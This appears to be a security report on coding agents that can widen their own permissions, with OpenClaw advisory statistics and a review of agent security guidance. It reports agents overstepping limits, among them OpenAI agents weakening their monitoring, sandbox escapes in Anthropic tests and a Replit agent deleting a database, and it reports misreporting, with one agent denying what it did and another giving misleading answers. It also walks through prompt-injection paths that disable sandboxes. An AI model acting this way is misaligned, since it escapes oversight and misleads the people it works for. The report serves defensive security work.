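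If a project can still propose wider permissions, the user's approval should cover only the version they saw. Claude Code and Gemini CLI record trust for a folder, whose contents can change with the next update, and Docker's sandbox flaw let a harmful update exploit an earlier approval. Crosley notes that direnv, which loads settings when a developer enters a folder, instead requires approval for every new or changed settings file. A coding agent could do the same for the few settings that start programs or remove prompts. Most updates don't touch those settings, so people would see the question rarely enough to read it. The approvals would have to be stored where neither the project nor the agent could edit them.

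## Self-granting trust: an agent that can change its own permissions

A coding agent spends most of its time filling in tool-call arguments and editing files. If one of those arguments or files controls what the agent may do, the agent can widen its own permissions during ordinary work, even in a project with harmless settings. OpenClaude had this flaw in a tool-call argument, and GitHub Copilot had it in a file. IBM's researchers think the problem may be unavoidable in an agent that acts with its user's full authority.

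### A sandbox switch in the tool call

OpenClaude is an open-source command-line coding agent that works with models from several providers. MITRE's *OpenClaude* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42074, describes how the model could turn off the sandbox meant to confine its commands.

Before version 0.5.1, OpenClaude's command tool accepted both a command and a switch that disabled the sandbox, and the model could set that switch in any tool call. A separate setting controlled whether commands could run outside the sandbox, and it allowed them to by default. A model that followed an injected instruction could therefore run any command directly on the user's machine.

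The flaw required both parts. The switch would have had no effect if the setting had been off by default, and if the model had not been given the switch as an argument, the permissive default would have mattered only to people who chose to use it.

The design also contradicted OpenClaude's own threat model, the project's account of who might attack it and whom it trusts. The threat model classed the language model as untrusted, which is sensible for a program that reads strangers' text. The sandbox was supposed to confine the language model, but the model decided whether the sandbox applied. Developers can find mistakes like this by checking, for each argument the model fills in, what would happen if an attacker chose the value.

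Such a switch is useful because some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox. Claude Code has a similar option but normally requires approval to use it, which is safer as long as the model can't give that approval itself.

The record lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 ("Critical"), and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. Both scores are slightly too high because they are calculated as if the victim doesn't have to do anything, when someone has to give the agent a task that brings it into contact with the attacker's text. When the record appeared on 2 June 2026, CISA noted a proof of concept but no attacks.

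Upgrading to version 0.5.1 or later fixes the flaw. Version 0.5.1 was out by 22 April 2026, when NewReleases' *github Gitlawb/openclaude v0.6.0* (2026) listed its successor. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) dates the advisory to 12 May, so users who waited for it before updating kept the flaw about three weeks longer than necessary.

### An approval rule in a file the agent could edit

CVE-2025-53773 let GitHub Copilot loosen its own restrictions by editing a file. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could change project files without approval, including the editor's settings file. That file also controlled when Copilot had to ask for approval. An instruction planted in source code could lead Copilot to relax this requirement and then run commands without asking.

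Many coding agents can edit project files freely but have to ask before they run a command. If the settings file that contains this rule is one of those files, the agent can edit it to give itself permission to run any command. A developer who reviews the agent's edits at the end of the job may be too late, because the new permission may already have taken effect. A sandbox that limits writing to the project folder doesn't prevent this, because the settings file is in that folder.

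MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, describes the flaw only as command injection that lets an attacker execute code locally. Microsoft published it on 12 August 2025 with a score of 7.8 ("High"), and CISA noted no exploitation at the time. The only product the record lists is Visual Studio 2022, and version 17.14.12 fixes the flaw there. However, the settings file that Wiz describes belongs to VS Code, a separate editor, so a company whose developers use Copilot in VS Code should make sure that it is up to date as well.

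Microsoft disclosed a related problem three months later. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists CVE-2025-62453, which let an attacker who already had some access bypass a security feature because the software did not properly validate the AI's output, a weakness labelled CWE-1426. That label would also fit the August flaw, because the editor let the model change the approval rules that restricted it.

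### Acting as the user

After their two penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues analysed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people talk to through messaging apps such as Telegram and iMessage. It can run commands, control a browser and change files on its owner's computer, usually with the owner's full rights.

OpenClaw has many defences, including containers for running tools and allowlists of the people who may address it in group chats. But the main session runs outside the sandbox by default, and the agent can access its own code and configuration. In theory, an instruction hidden in a file, a photo or a web search result could make the agent switch off its security features one by one. The only defence Eykholt and colleagues list for the configuration is a rule-based audit. They warn that this audit can miss a policy that looks valid but isn't what the user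 intended.

The danger is greatest when the owner's account can run administrator commands without a password. The agent can then install system updates, which the owner may want, but an attacker who compromises the session can also change passwords and keep control of the computer.

Eykholt and colleagues call this "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user", not a bug or an oversight. The argument for this view is strong. Operating systems mostly grant permissions to accounts, so a program that a user starts can usually change whatever the user can change. If the user can turn off a protection without entering a password or otherwise proving who they are, the agent can too.

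However, an agent doesn't need all of its user's authority to be useful, and the people who install it can decide where its rules are kept:

| Where the rules are | Can an agent with the user's rights change them? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes, as part of its normal work | No protection from the agent |
| User's home folder | Yes, unless a sandbox blocks writing there | Depends on the sandbox working |
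| File that only an administrator can write | No, unless the agent can get administrator rights | Someone has to manage the file |
| Outside the agent's virtual machine | No, even if it controls everything inside | The agent has less access to the user's own files and programs |

A company can stop an agent from changing its own rules by using mandatory access control, which the same IBM paper recommends alongside accounts with few privileges. An administrator sets rules for a program, and they apply even if the owner of a file would allow more. Linux has two well-known systems of this kind, SELinux and AppArmor. With either, an administrator can let an agent read its configuration but not write to it, even when the agent runs under the account that owns the file. The agent can still act for its user in most other things.

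OpenClaw's users can also change the default. For users who must run a smaller model, OpenClaw's documentation recommends sandboxing every session, limiting file access and allowing only read-only tools. Tying this advice to model size is odd because, although stronger models may resist injected instructions better, a single successful injection is enough to compromise an agent that can edit its own configuration.

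IBM's claim is therefore right about an agent that must be able to do everything its owner can, including administering the computer, but few people need such an agent. Someone who wants an assistant to sort email and book trains loses little if it can't edit its own configuration. For system updates, the owner could use a separate program that only installs updates and takes no other instructions from the agent.

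### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents also exceed their permissions without a planted instruction. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Anthropic has measured a related tendency by placing models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the November results, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

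A twelvefold drop is a large improvement, and it suggests that developers can make models much less likely to overstep. But if an agent has a permission it shouldn't have, developers should remove it, even if the agent uses it only 3% of the time.

The percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because most working sandboxes are presumably more secure than one that Anthropic weakened on purpose. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

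The test measured how often models crossed a boundary. An agent that rewrites its own rules poses a further risk because the change can outlast the task. An unauthorised use of a credential may affect only one task, but a relaxed approval rule affects every later task that uses the same settings, including those in which the agent reads hostile content.

### Keeping policy out of the agent's reach

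The most reliable remedy is to store the rules where the agent can't write. In a company, this usually means that the settings are centrally managed and owned by an administrator, and that the agent runs under an account that can't obtain administrator rights. On Linux and macOS, a program that can write to a folder can generally replace the files in it, so the folder that holds the rules needs protection as well as the rules file. The runtime that reads the rules also needs protection, because an agent that can edit the runtime can bypass the rules without changing them.

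The operating system should enforce the protection of policy files. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code rule forbidding a command matches the command as written, so it has the usual gaps of a command filter. A sandbox can block writes to the files if its file restrictions are on. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that turns those restrictions off while keeping the network limits. Anyone who uses this setting has to protect the policy files another way.

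The agent's own settings may not be the only files that need protection. In July 2026, Pillar Security found that programs outside a sandbox may later trust files that an agent wrote inside it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*). Administrators should therefore identify which other programs on the machine read and act on files in the project folder, and restrict the agent's write access to those files as well.

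A runtime can also stop when its policy changes unexpectedly. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic added an option for people who run Claude Code sessions by remote control. The operator names a settings file that applies to every session, and if the file changes, no new session starts until the operator restarts the service. Tampering with the file therefore interrupts the work instead of quietly loosening the rules. The operator still has to check the file before restarting, because a restart puts the altered version into effect.

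These restrictions are sometimes inconvenient, because people may want an agent to change its own settings. A developer who is tired of approving the same test command may tell the agent to stop asking. If the agent can't write to the settings, it can still draft the change for the developer to apply. This takes a few seconds longer, but the developer sees what the new rule permits. Requests to tighten the rules need less care, so a runtime can let an agent give up a permission immediately, as long as the agent can't take it back without approval.

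### Approval by a separate party

An agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs access to another folder or network destination. It should be able to request that access, but a person or a separate system has to decide whether to grant it.

The answer must reach the runtime by a route the agent can't use. A confirmation box is a poor safeguard if the agent can operate the mouse or the browser. The runtime should also write its own description of the requested change instead of passing on the model's explanation, because a model following an injected instruction may give a harmless-sounding reason for a dangerous request.

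oc-config-gate, a small add-on for OpenClaw, shows both the value and the difficulty of a separate check. According to its *Security Model*, it requires approval before most agents can change OpenClaw's configuration. Before applying an approved change, it checks that the configuration is still the version the change was based on, so an old approval can't overwrite newer settings. But it is designed for agents that may have shell access, and it blocks direct edits by looking for common patterns in their tool calls. This command filter has the weaknesses that IBM's testers and Adversa AI found in other filters. The protection would be much stronger if the operating system also prevented the agents from writing to the configuration file.

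The separate party can be a program. According to Anthropic's notes for July 2026, a classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode now decides on certain risky commands that used to open a permission dialog. This separates the decision from the agent doing the work and avoids human fatigue, but Anthropic's early test showed that the classifier makes mistakes.

A classifier is a reasonable choice for approving a single command, where a mistake may do limited harm. A person should approve lasting changes to the rules, because one wrong answer affects all later work. People are poor at judging a stream of approval prompts, but a team that sets its permissions sensibly should see few requests for lasting changes, so a reviewer can spend several minutes on each.

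Temporary permission, like the short-lived registry access Tuttle suggests, is often enough. The next job starts with the original rules, so nobody has to remember to restore them.

### Recording changes of privilege

A company also needs to know when an agent's permissions change. A useful log entry contains the old and new values, the job that led to the change, and the person or program that approved it. With these, an investigator can tell whether a developer widened the permissions deliberately or an agent did so while trying to finish a task.

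Such a log can be short enough to read. Suppose 300 developers use agents that run 60,000 commands a day, but the agents' permission settings change only five times a day. One person can easily check those five changes every morning, although nobody can review all the commands. The security team can also compare the settings on each machine with the approved version. If they differ and the log contains no approval, someone should stop the agent and find out why.

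The runtime or the operating system should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work can be false, as OpenAI found. The entries should go straight to another machine, since an agent with the user's rights may be able to edit a local file. The agent also shouldn't be able to stop the program that sends them. The receiving system can also raise an alarm if log entries stop arriving while the agent is still making requests to its model provider.

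## How common the weaknesses are: the OpenClaw advisories

The cases so far show how each weakness works but not how often it occurs. Some counting is possible for OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that IBM's researchers analysed. Between 31 January and 15 May 2026, the project published 602 security advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix.

### Where the flaws were

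*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories filed up to 15 April by the part of the system where the flaw occurs and by the type of attack, such as impersonating a trusted sender, getting around a rule or injecting a prompt. It arranges attacks in six stages. Five come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, and the paper adds a sixth, "context manipulation", for attacks that change what the model treats as true without running any code.

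Their counts are for the first axis:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval and allowlist | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls (files, browser, commands) | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

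The gateway connects all the other parts and checks who may use them. It also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

Many of the channel flaws repeat the mistake of recognising permitted senders by a display name or username, which another person may be able to adopt. OpenClaw has separate code for each of 15 messaging platforms, and the code for several of them made this mistake. The fix was to accept only the permanent ID that the platform assigns. For Telegram, one of OpenClaw's tests had checked that it accepted usernames. The developers reversed the test, so it now checks that OpenClaw refuses them.

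Although research on agent security has concentrated on prompt injection and other input, few advisories concern the text the model reads. This is probably because an advisory needs a specific fault that a developer can fix, and no patch stops a model from following injected instructions.

One of the taxonomy's three main findings about how the flaws arise is that modest flaws can combine into a more serious one. Three flaws in the gateway and the program that runs commands on the user's machine, each of moderate or high severity on its own, together let an outsider without a login run code on that machine. OpenClaw has fixed all three. One of them let a remote user who could run commands also change the rules for approving them. That is self-granting trust, but the table counts it under the gateway, so counting flaws by location can hide the type of mistake.

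OpenClaw's command allowlist assumed that software can tell what a command will do by analysing its text. Suwansathit and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption, because it holds only if the developers have foreseen every way of writing a command. In February, OpenClaw fixed three separately reported flaws that broke the assumption in unrelated ways. The command filters in IBM's test and Adversa AI's survey had the same problem.

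The third finding is that an attack can avoid the command controls. A *skill* is a folder of instructions that teaches the agent a new task. One skill in OpenClaw's public registry posed as a finance tool and told people to install a harmful program first. The agent passed this instruction on. A user who trusted the agent would run the program personally, so the allowlist would not check it. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them so that any alteration can be detected, and marking their text as third-party material when the model reads it.

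They attribute all of this to OpenClaw's design, in which each part makes its own trust decisions and no single check covers the whole path from a message to a command.

### ClawAudit's five categories

Zhang and colleagues used the advisories to find out whether automated tools could have caught the flaws in the source code. To decide what to look for, they started from STRIDE, a checklist Microsoft uses to identify threats to a system. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst marks each place where untrusted data enters a more trusted part of the system, then asks which of the six could happen there.

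They left out repudiation, which concerns logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only when a program runs. They split tampering in two because an attacker can tamper with either the prompt or the resulting action, and different code guards each:

| STRIDE threat | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Outside text contaminates the agent's memory |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | Command injection |
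| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A missing sandbox |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | Passwords in a log |
| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | A missing login check |

They then wrote ClawAudit, a set of 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, two widely used code scanners. Semgrep searches a program's text for suspicious patterns. CodeQL turns the program into a database and runs queries on it, so it can find, for example, a function that opens a file without calling any of the usual safety checks.

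Of the 602 advisories, 446 had a fix that the researchers could locate and code that the scanners could read. They wrote the rules using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026, then tested the rules once on the 217 published later. The test resembles real use, in which a team writes rules based on past flaws and hopes they catch new ones.

*Recall* is the share of known flaws that a tool finds. On the later advisories, ClawAudit raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Recall with ClawAudit was similar on the earlier advisories, at 65.5% and 79.0%, so the rules had not simply been fitted to the earlier examples. General scanning rules mainly target mistakes typical of web applications, but an agent's code does different things. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws in which a file link led the agent out of a permitted folder,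 while ClawAudit found 13 of them.

However, the scoring was lenient. Each test copy contained only the files that the fix had changed, and any alert in those files, even an unrelated one, counted as finding the flaw. This favours a tool that raises many alerts. On the full OpenClaw code, CodeQL's standard queries raised 216 alerts, and the version with ClawAudit raised 3,756. The improvement is too large and too consistent across types of flaw to be mostly luck, but the true recall is probably lower than the published figures.

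### Why false alarms limit the use of scanners

Zhang and colleagues ran both versions of ClawAudit on OpenClaw's code as it stood on 5 June 2026 and checked 25 alerts from each. Only 3 of each 25 were correct, a *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct) of 12%. They counted an alert as correct if the code matched the weakness the rule describes, which is easier to show than exploitability.

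One reviewer labelled a sample of 50 alerts, so the figure is rough. The sample also covered many rules, and the rules that raise the most alerts produced no correct ones, so precision across all the alerts may be even lower.

Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 alerts. At 15 minutes each, a developer would need about 870 hours, or 22 working weeks, to check them all. Its precision was 12%, which means about seven false alarms for every real flaw. A volunteer project can't spare that much time, and people who see so many false alarms may start dismissing alerts unread.

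Even much better precision can leave maintainers with unwelcome work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 published vulnerability reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source code.

A team could still run ClawAudit's narrow rules, which produced all six correct alerts, on newly changed code only. It would need another method for mistakes that aren't visible in the code. A denylist with a missing entry looks the same as a complete one, and ClawAudit found at most half of those flaws.

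### Counting under the four classes

Zhang and colleagues publish counts by CWE label, which makes a rough recount under the four classes possible:

| Weakness | Advisories | Closest of the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 30 | Command injection |
| Incomplete denylist (CWE-184) | 16 | Command injection, if the list covers commands |
| Outside control of a setting (CWE-15) | 10 | Fits twice: command injection and self-granting trust |
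| Protection mechanism failure (CWE-693) | 8 | Fail-open isolation, in part |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 20 | Unbounded egress, in part |
| Spoofed identity, or a resource the user can choose (CWE-290, CWE-639) | 16 | Self-granting trust, in part |
| Escapes from a permitted folder, and changes after a check (CWE-22, CWE-59, CWE-367) | 56 | Outside, unless isolation includes barriers that ran but failed |
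| Missing or faulty login and permission checks (nine labels) | 162 | Outside |
| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400, CWE-770) | 23 | Outside |
| Four other common labels | 27 | Mostly outside |
| Labels with four advisories or fewer | About 78 | Not sorted |

The recount is approximate because it relies on the advisories' labels, not their text. The four classes cover about 100 of the 446 advisories (22%), or about 156 (35%) if folder escapes are included. The unsorted labels could raise either figure.

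Outside control of a setting fits two categories because a setting can affect which commands need approval and also what an approved command does, as in Cursor's allowlist flaw. Some container flaws also fit two categories. OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence them, including the agent, could weaken the isolation. The fix was mostly new code, with 691 lines added and 6 removed, because OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had almost no protection of its own.

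The largest group falls outside all four classes. A missing login check lets a stranger give the agent orders directly, without planting instructions in a web page or getting past a filter. The taxonomy supports this, since 51% of its advisories concern the gateway and messaging channels, which decide whose messages the agent accepts. But both studies draw on largely the same advisories, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

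These flaws are familiar but still dangerous. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents with a case study of OpenClaw, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 vulnerable to known methods of running code remotely. An owner should first make sure that strangers can't connect to the agent.

### How far the counts can be trusted

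The counts come from one project that grew very quickly, and they partly reflect who was looking for flaws and where they looked. The security company AISLE says its autonomous AI system found the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 advisories. In February, command approval was the largest category in the taxonomy, with 24.2% of the advisories. By April its count had risen from 46 to 77, but its share had fallen to 16.4%, putting it in third place, because researchers had reported many more flaws in the gateway and the channels.

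*ASTELD* reports that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs in the first five months after OpenClaw became popular, and that security vendors, using different counting rules, gave larger totals. Comparing two agents by their number of advisories would mostly measure how carefully people had examined each one and how readily its developers publish advisories.

User complaints show a different mix of weaknesses. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected security complaints about OpenClaw from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues and gave them 521 CWE labels. Access problems again came first, with 35.3%, followed by exposure of sensitive data with 18.4% and injection with 16.7%. Network weaknesses made up only 4.2%. CWE-200, the most common label in the exposure group, appears on just 10 of the 446 advisories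 that Zhang and colleagues studied. Users notice a leaked key whether the cause is a bug or their own configuration, but a project usually publishes an advisory only for a bug. However, Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit what users described.

This difference matters most for fail-open isolation and unbounded egress, which are often deliberate defaults. An owner who keeps OpenClaw's unsandboxed default or leaves the network open has not found a bug, so either choice is unlikely to lead to an advisory. The low counts for these two classes are therefore poor evidence that they are rare. The IBM team found an open network in both products it tested.

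Nobody has yet repeated the count on a comparable agent. Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to apply to other agents that run on a user's computer, but they tested only OpenClaw. Other agents also have serious flaws. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks on modes without permission checks.

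OpenClaw has improved since the spring. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in an audit, two of high severity and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all the flaws that required action, so anyone with an older version should update.

### The same fault under different names

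These weaknesses are also hard to count because researchers give the same fault different names. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on what happens once an agent's decision reaches the operating system. It sorts them into 17 categories by the mechanism they study and finds that papers in different categories rarely cite one another.

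His clearest example is two groups of papers that don't cite each other or use each other's terms. One group studies *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaws, in which an agent checks a file or web page and then acts after it has changed. The other studies MCP tools whose descriptions contain malicious instructions. An agent may check a tool's description only when it first connects, and trust the tool from then on. In both cases, the agent relies on an old check of something that can change, and checking again immediately before use might help with both.

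The same fault also appears under other descriptions in Docker's sandbox flaw and the Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw. In Docker's sandbox, an old approval also applied to a harmful update. The OpenClaw audit found differences between what an initial check covered and what the agent later did. Someone searching for CWE-367, the label for time-of-check flaws, might miss both.

A single flaw can also have several names. In CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code started a project's servers too early. The official record lists this flaw as code injection, while Rashidi describes it as a race between the user's decision about trust and the project's code. It is also self-granting trust, because the project's settings approved its own servers. Each name suggests a different remedy: screening the code, waiting for the user's answer, or ignoring approvals that come from the project.

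Rashidi traces most of the 17 categories to four root causes. Agents don't separate content from instructions. They check permission once and rely on it indefinitely. Their rules cover whether an action is allowed but not whether the user wants it now. The fourth cause is that researchers test defences against attacks they designed themselves instead of failures from real use. The first three help explain why the four classes overlap, since one cause can produce flaws in several places.

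Rashidi did the review alone and did not search exhaustively. He also put each paper in only one category, which makes the field look more divided than it is. Control of outgoing traffic is one of eight categories with a single paper, so either few people have studied it or he missed their work.

He also found that research on access control does not address agents that overstep without an attacker. In one benchmark he covers, Claude Code never took unrequested actions when the prompt stated the limits of the task, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. The agent already had permission for such actions, so a permission system might not have stopped them. None of the access-control papers in the review cites this result, and the benchmark did not test whether their systems would have helped.

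## What governments and standards bodies ask for

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on agents. The 30-page document is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

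The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the other five agencies co-wrote, is for organisations that build, sell or run agents, particularly in government and critical infrastructure. The agencies advise them to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

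### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

*Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, which is a typical confused deputy attack. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

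*Design and configuration* risks include unvetted components, weak separation between agents, and permissions that the system checks only at startup. Checking permissions only at startup is the time-of-check fault that Rashidi found under several names.

*Behaviour* risks cover agents that do something nobody intended, with or without an attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

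*Structural* risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, which can let one error spread. *Accountability* risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell afterwards which one went wrong.

The agencies argue that agents belong in existing security programmes because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same threats. IBM's penetration tests support this, since most of the faults the testers exploited would have been faults in any hosted service. But the agencies concede that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. In IBM's tests, for example, the company's monitoring treated the agent's actions as trusted because they came from inside.

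### Advice on the four classes

The agencies recommend defending against command injection by checking and sanitising everything an agent takes in, filtering for prompt injection, and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. But input screening can't catch every instruction hidden in free text, and a list of tools doesn't limit what an approved tool can do. The testers attacked through an approved tool, the terminal in IBM's GitHub assistant. The agencies don't discuss replacing the shell with fixed operations or passing each argument separately, although both address the cause.

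Two of their recommendations bear on fail-open isolation, and they can conflict. One is that agents should by default stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. The other is "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. A vendor could cite the second to justify running commands without a sandbox. The two are compatible only if the functions that continue don't need the missing protection. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, can still answer questions when its virtual machine fails.

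The agencies also want regular assessments of whether agents can get around their safeguards. To detect a sandbox that never started, assessors would have to test the machines agents run on, since a missing package may affect only some machines.

The agencies recommend that a person review or approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, and they give network egress as an example. Reviewing every request is impractical for busy agents. If a company's agents make 200,000 requests a day and each review takes ten seconds, the company needs about 70 people reviewing for eight hours a day. It is more workable for a person to approve each new destination and for a firewall to enforce the resulting list. The agencies recommend data-loss controls tuned to agents, but unlike Eykholt and colleagues, they don't recommend a list of permitted destinations.

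Their advice on self-granting trust is the most direct. Organisations should "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges", log every privilege change and audit those changes regularly. OpenClaude's sandbox switch and Copilot's editable approval rule both broke the first rule.

The agencies add that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This also rules out the flaw in CVE-2026-33068, because a stranger who writes a repository's settings file is neither a designer nor an operator. It is less clear how the rule applies to the classifiers in Claude Code and Cursor, which decide whether a command can run without approval. The vendor designed the classifier and the operator may have chosen to use it, but a model judges each command. The agencies probably don't mean to forbid this, since they also recommend using a second agent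 to check new tasks against policy.

### 108 practices in no order

The agencies list 108 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but don't rank them. They present improving staff's AI literacy the same way as limiting an agent's privileges, although limiting privileges would have done far more to contain the attacks in IBM's tests. Even at two working days per practice, one person would need about ten months to complete the list, so most organisations will have to choose where to start.

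The guidance also sets few technical thresholds. The agencies recommend rate limits, regular audits and anomaly detection, but give no rate, interval or acceptable number of missed attacks. This is understandable, because the document is for both software companies and defence departments, and any fixed number would be wrong for many readers and soon out of date. However, a company that audits its agents' permissions daily and one that does so yearly can both say they follow the advice.

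The guidance doesn't include a test of compliance either, so a customer learns little when a vendor says it follows the guidance. The customer will learn more by asking what the product does when its sandbox can't start, and then testing that case.

### The OWASP list for agents

The agencies refer readers to OWASP, among others, for help in identifying threats. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Each of the ten risks has a code that starts with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The descriptions below follow the definitions that Sotiropoulos (2026), a leader of the project, gave a month later in *Agentic Security*. The last column approximately matches the risks to the four classes.

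| Entry | What it covers | Closest of the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | A way in to all four |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Command injection; unbounded egress |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains authority it shouldn't have, often through inherited credentials | Self-granting trust, in part |
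| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, plug-in or MCP server from outside is harmful | Self-granting trust, if a project approves its own servers |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Command injection; fail-open isolation, in part |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or sources affects later work | None |
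| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | None, but it weakens approval prompts |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Self-granting trust, if the agent loosens its own rules |

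Neither fail-open isolation nor unbounded egress has its own entry in the OWASP list. OWASP mostly names risks after what goes wrong, whereas these two classes describe a missing control. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. The attack began with goal hijack, but the data got out because a permitted Microsoft service forwarded it. A company that files its incidents by ASI code could therefore record several leaks without noticing that they share an egress problem.

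Two papers connect OWASP's list of ten risks to sandboxing in different ways. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes ASI05 as code execution that results from sandboxing failures, although OWASP's definition is about unsafe code and doesn't require a sandbox to fail. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) matches the entries to controls for a coding agent on a single computer, and lists operating-system sandboxing as a control for ASI02, ASI03 and ASI05. If that sandbox fails open, the agent runs without a control for all three risks.

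The same paper leaves out ASI10 on the grounds that a rogue agent has to operate undetected across a whole environment, which a single coding agent doesn't do. But Sotiropoulos's example of ASI10 is a coding agent on the development platform Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. His reading is more useful here because an agent can rewrite its own permissions on a single computer.

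*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's lists as hard to turn into controls and too general about how attacks appear in practice. Cisco was presenting its own framework, but the table above supports the first criticism, because one control can address several entries and one entry can need several controls. OWASP may be addressing this. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the Agent Control Standard had been donated to it, to extend its guidance towards practical enforcement while agents run.

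OWASP also has an older list for applications that use language models, whether or not they act as agents. OWASP (2026) dates the new edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which was sixth in the 2025 edition. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Improper output handling is the entry closest to command injection because it covers model output that reaches other programs unchecked. It was fifth in 2025 and comes last in SC Media's account.

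This is the first edition in which OWASP compared its experts' ranking with a large body of incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed at the top even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, said in OWASP's announcement that experts and incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. That supports limiting what an agent can do before trying to perfect the screening of what it reads. The low count for prompt injection is weaker evidence, because it often can't be identified as the cause from logs.

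### NIST's unfinished overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a more specific standard. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use and many companies have adopted. An *overlay* adapts a selection of those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST released a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 and an outline of the first overlay in January 2026.

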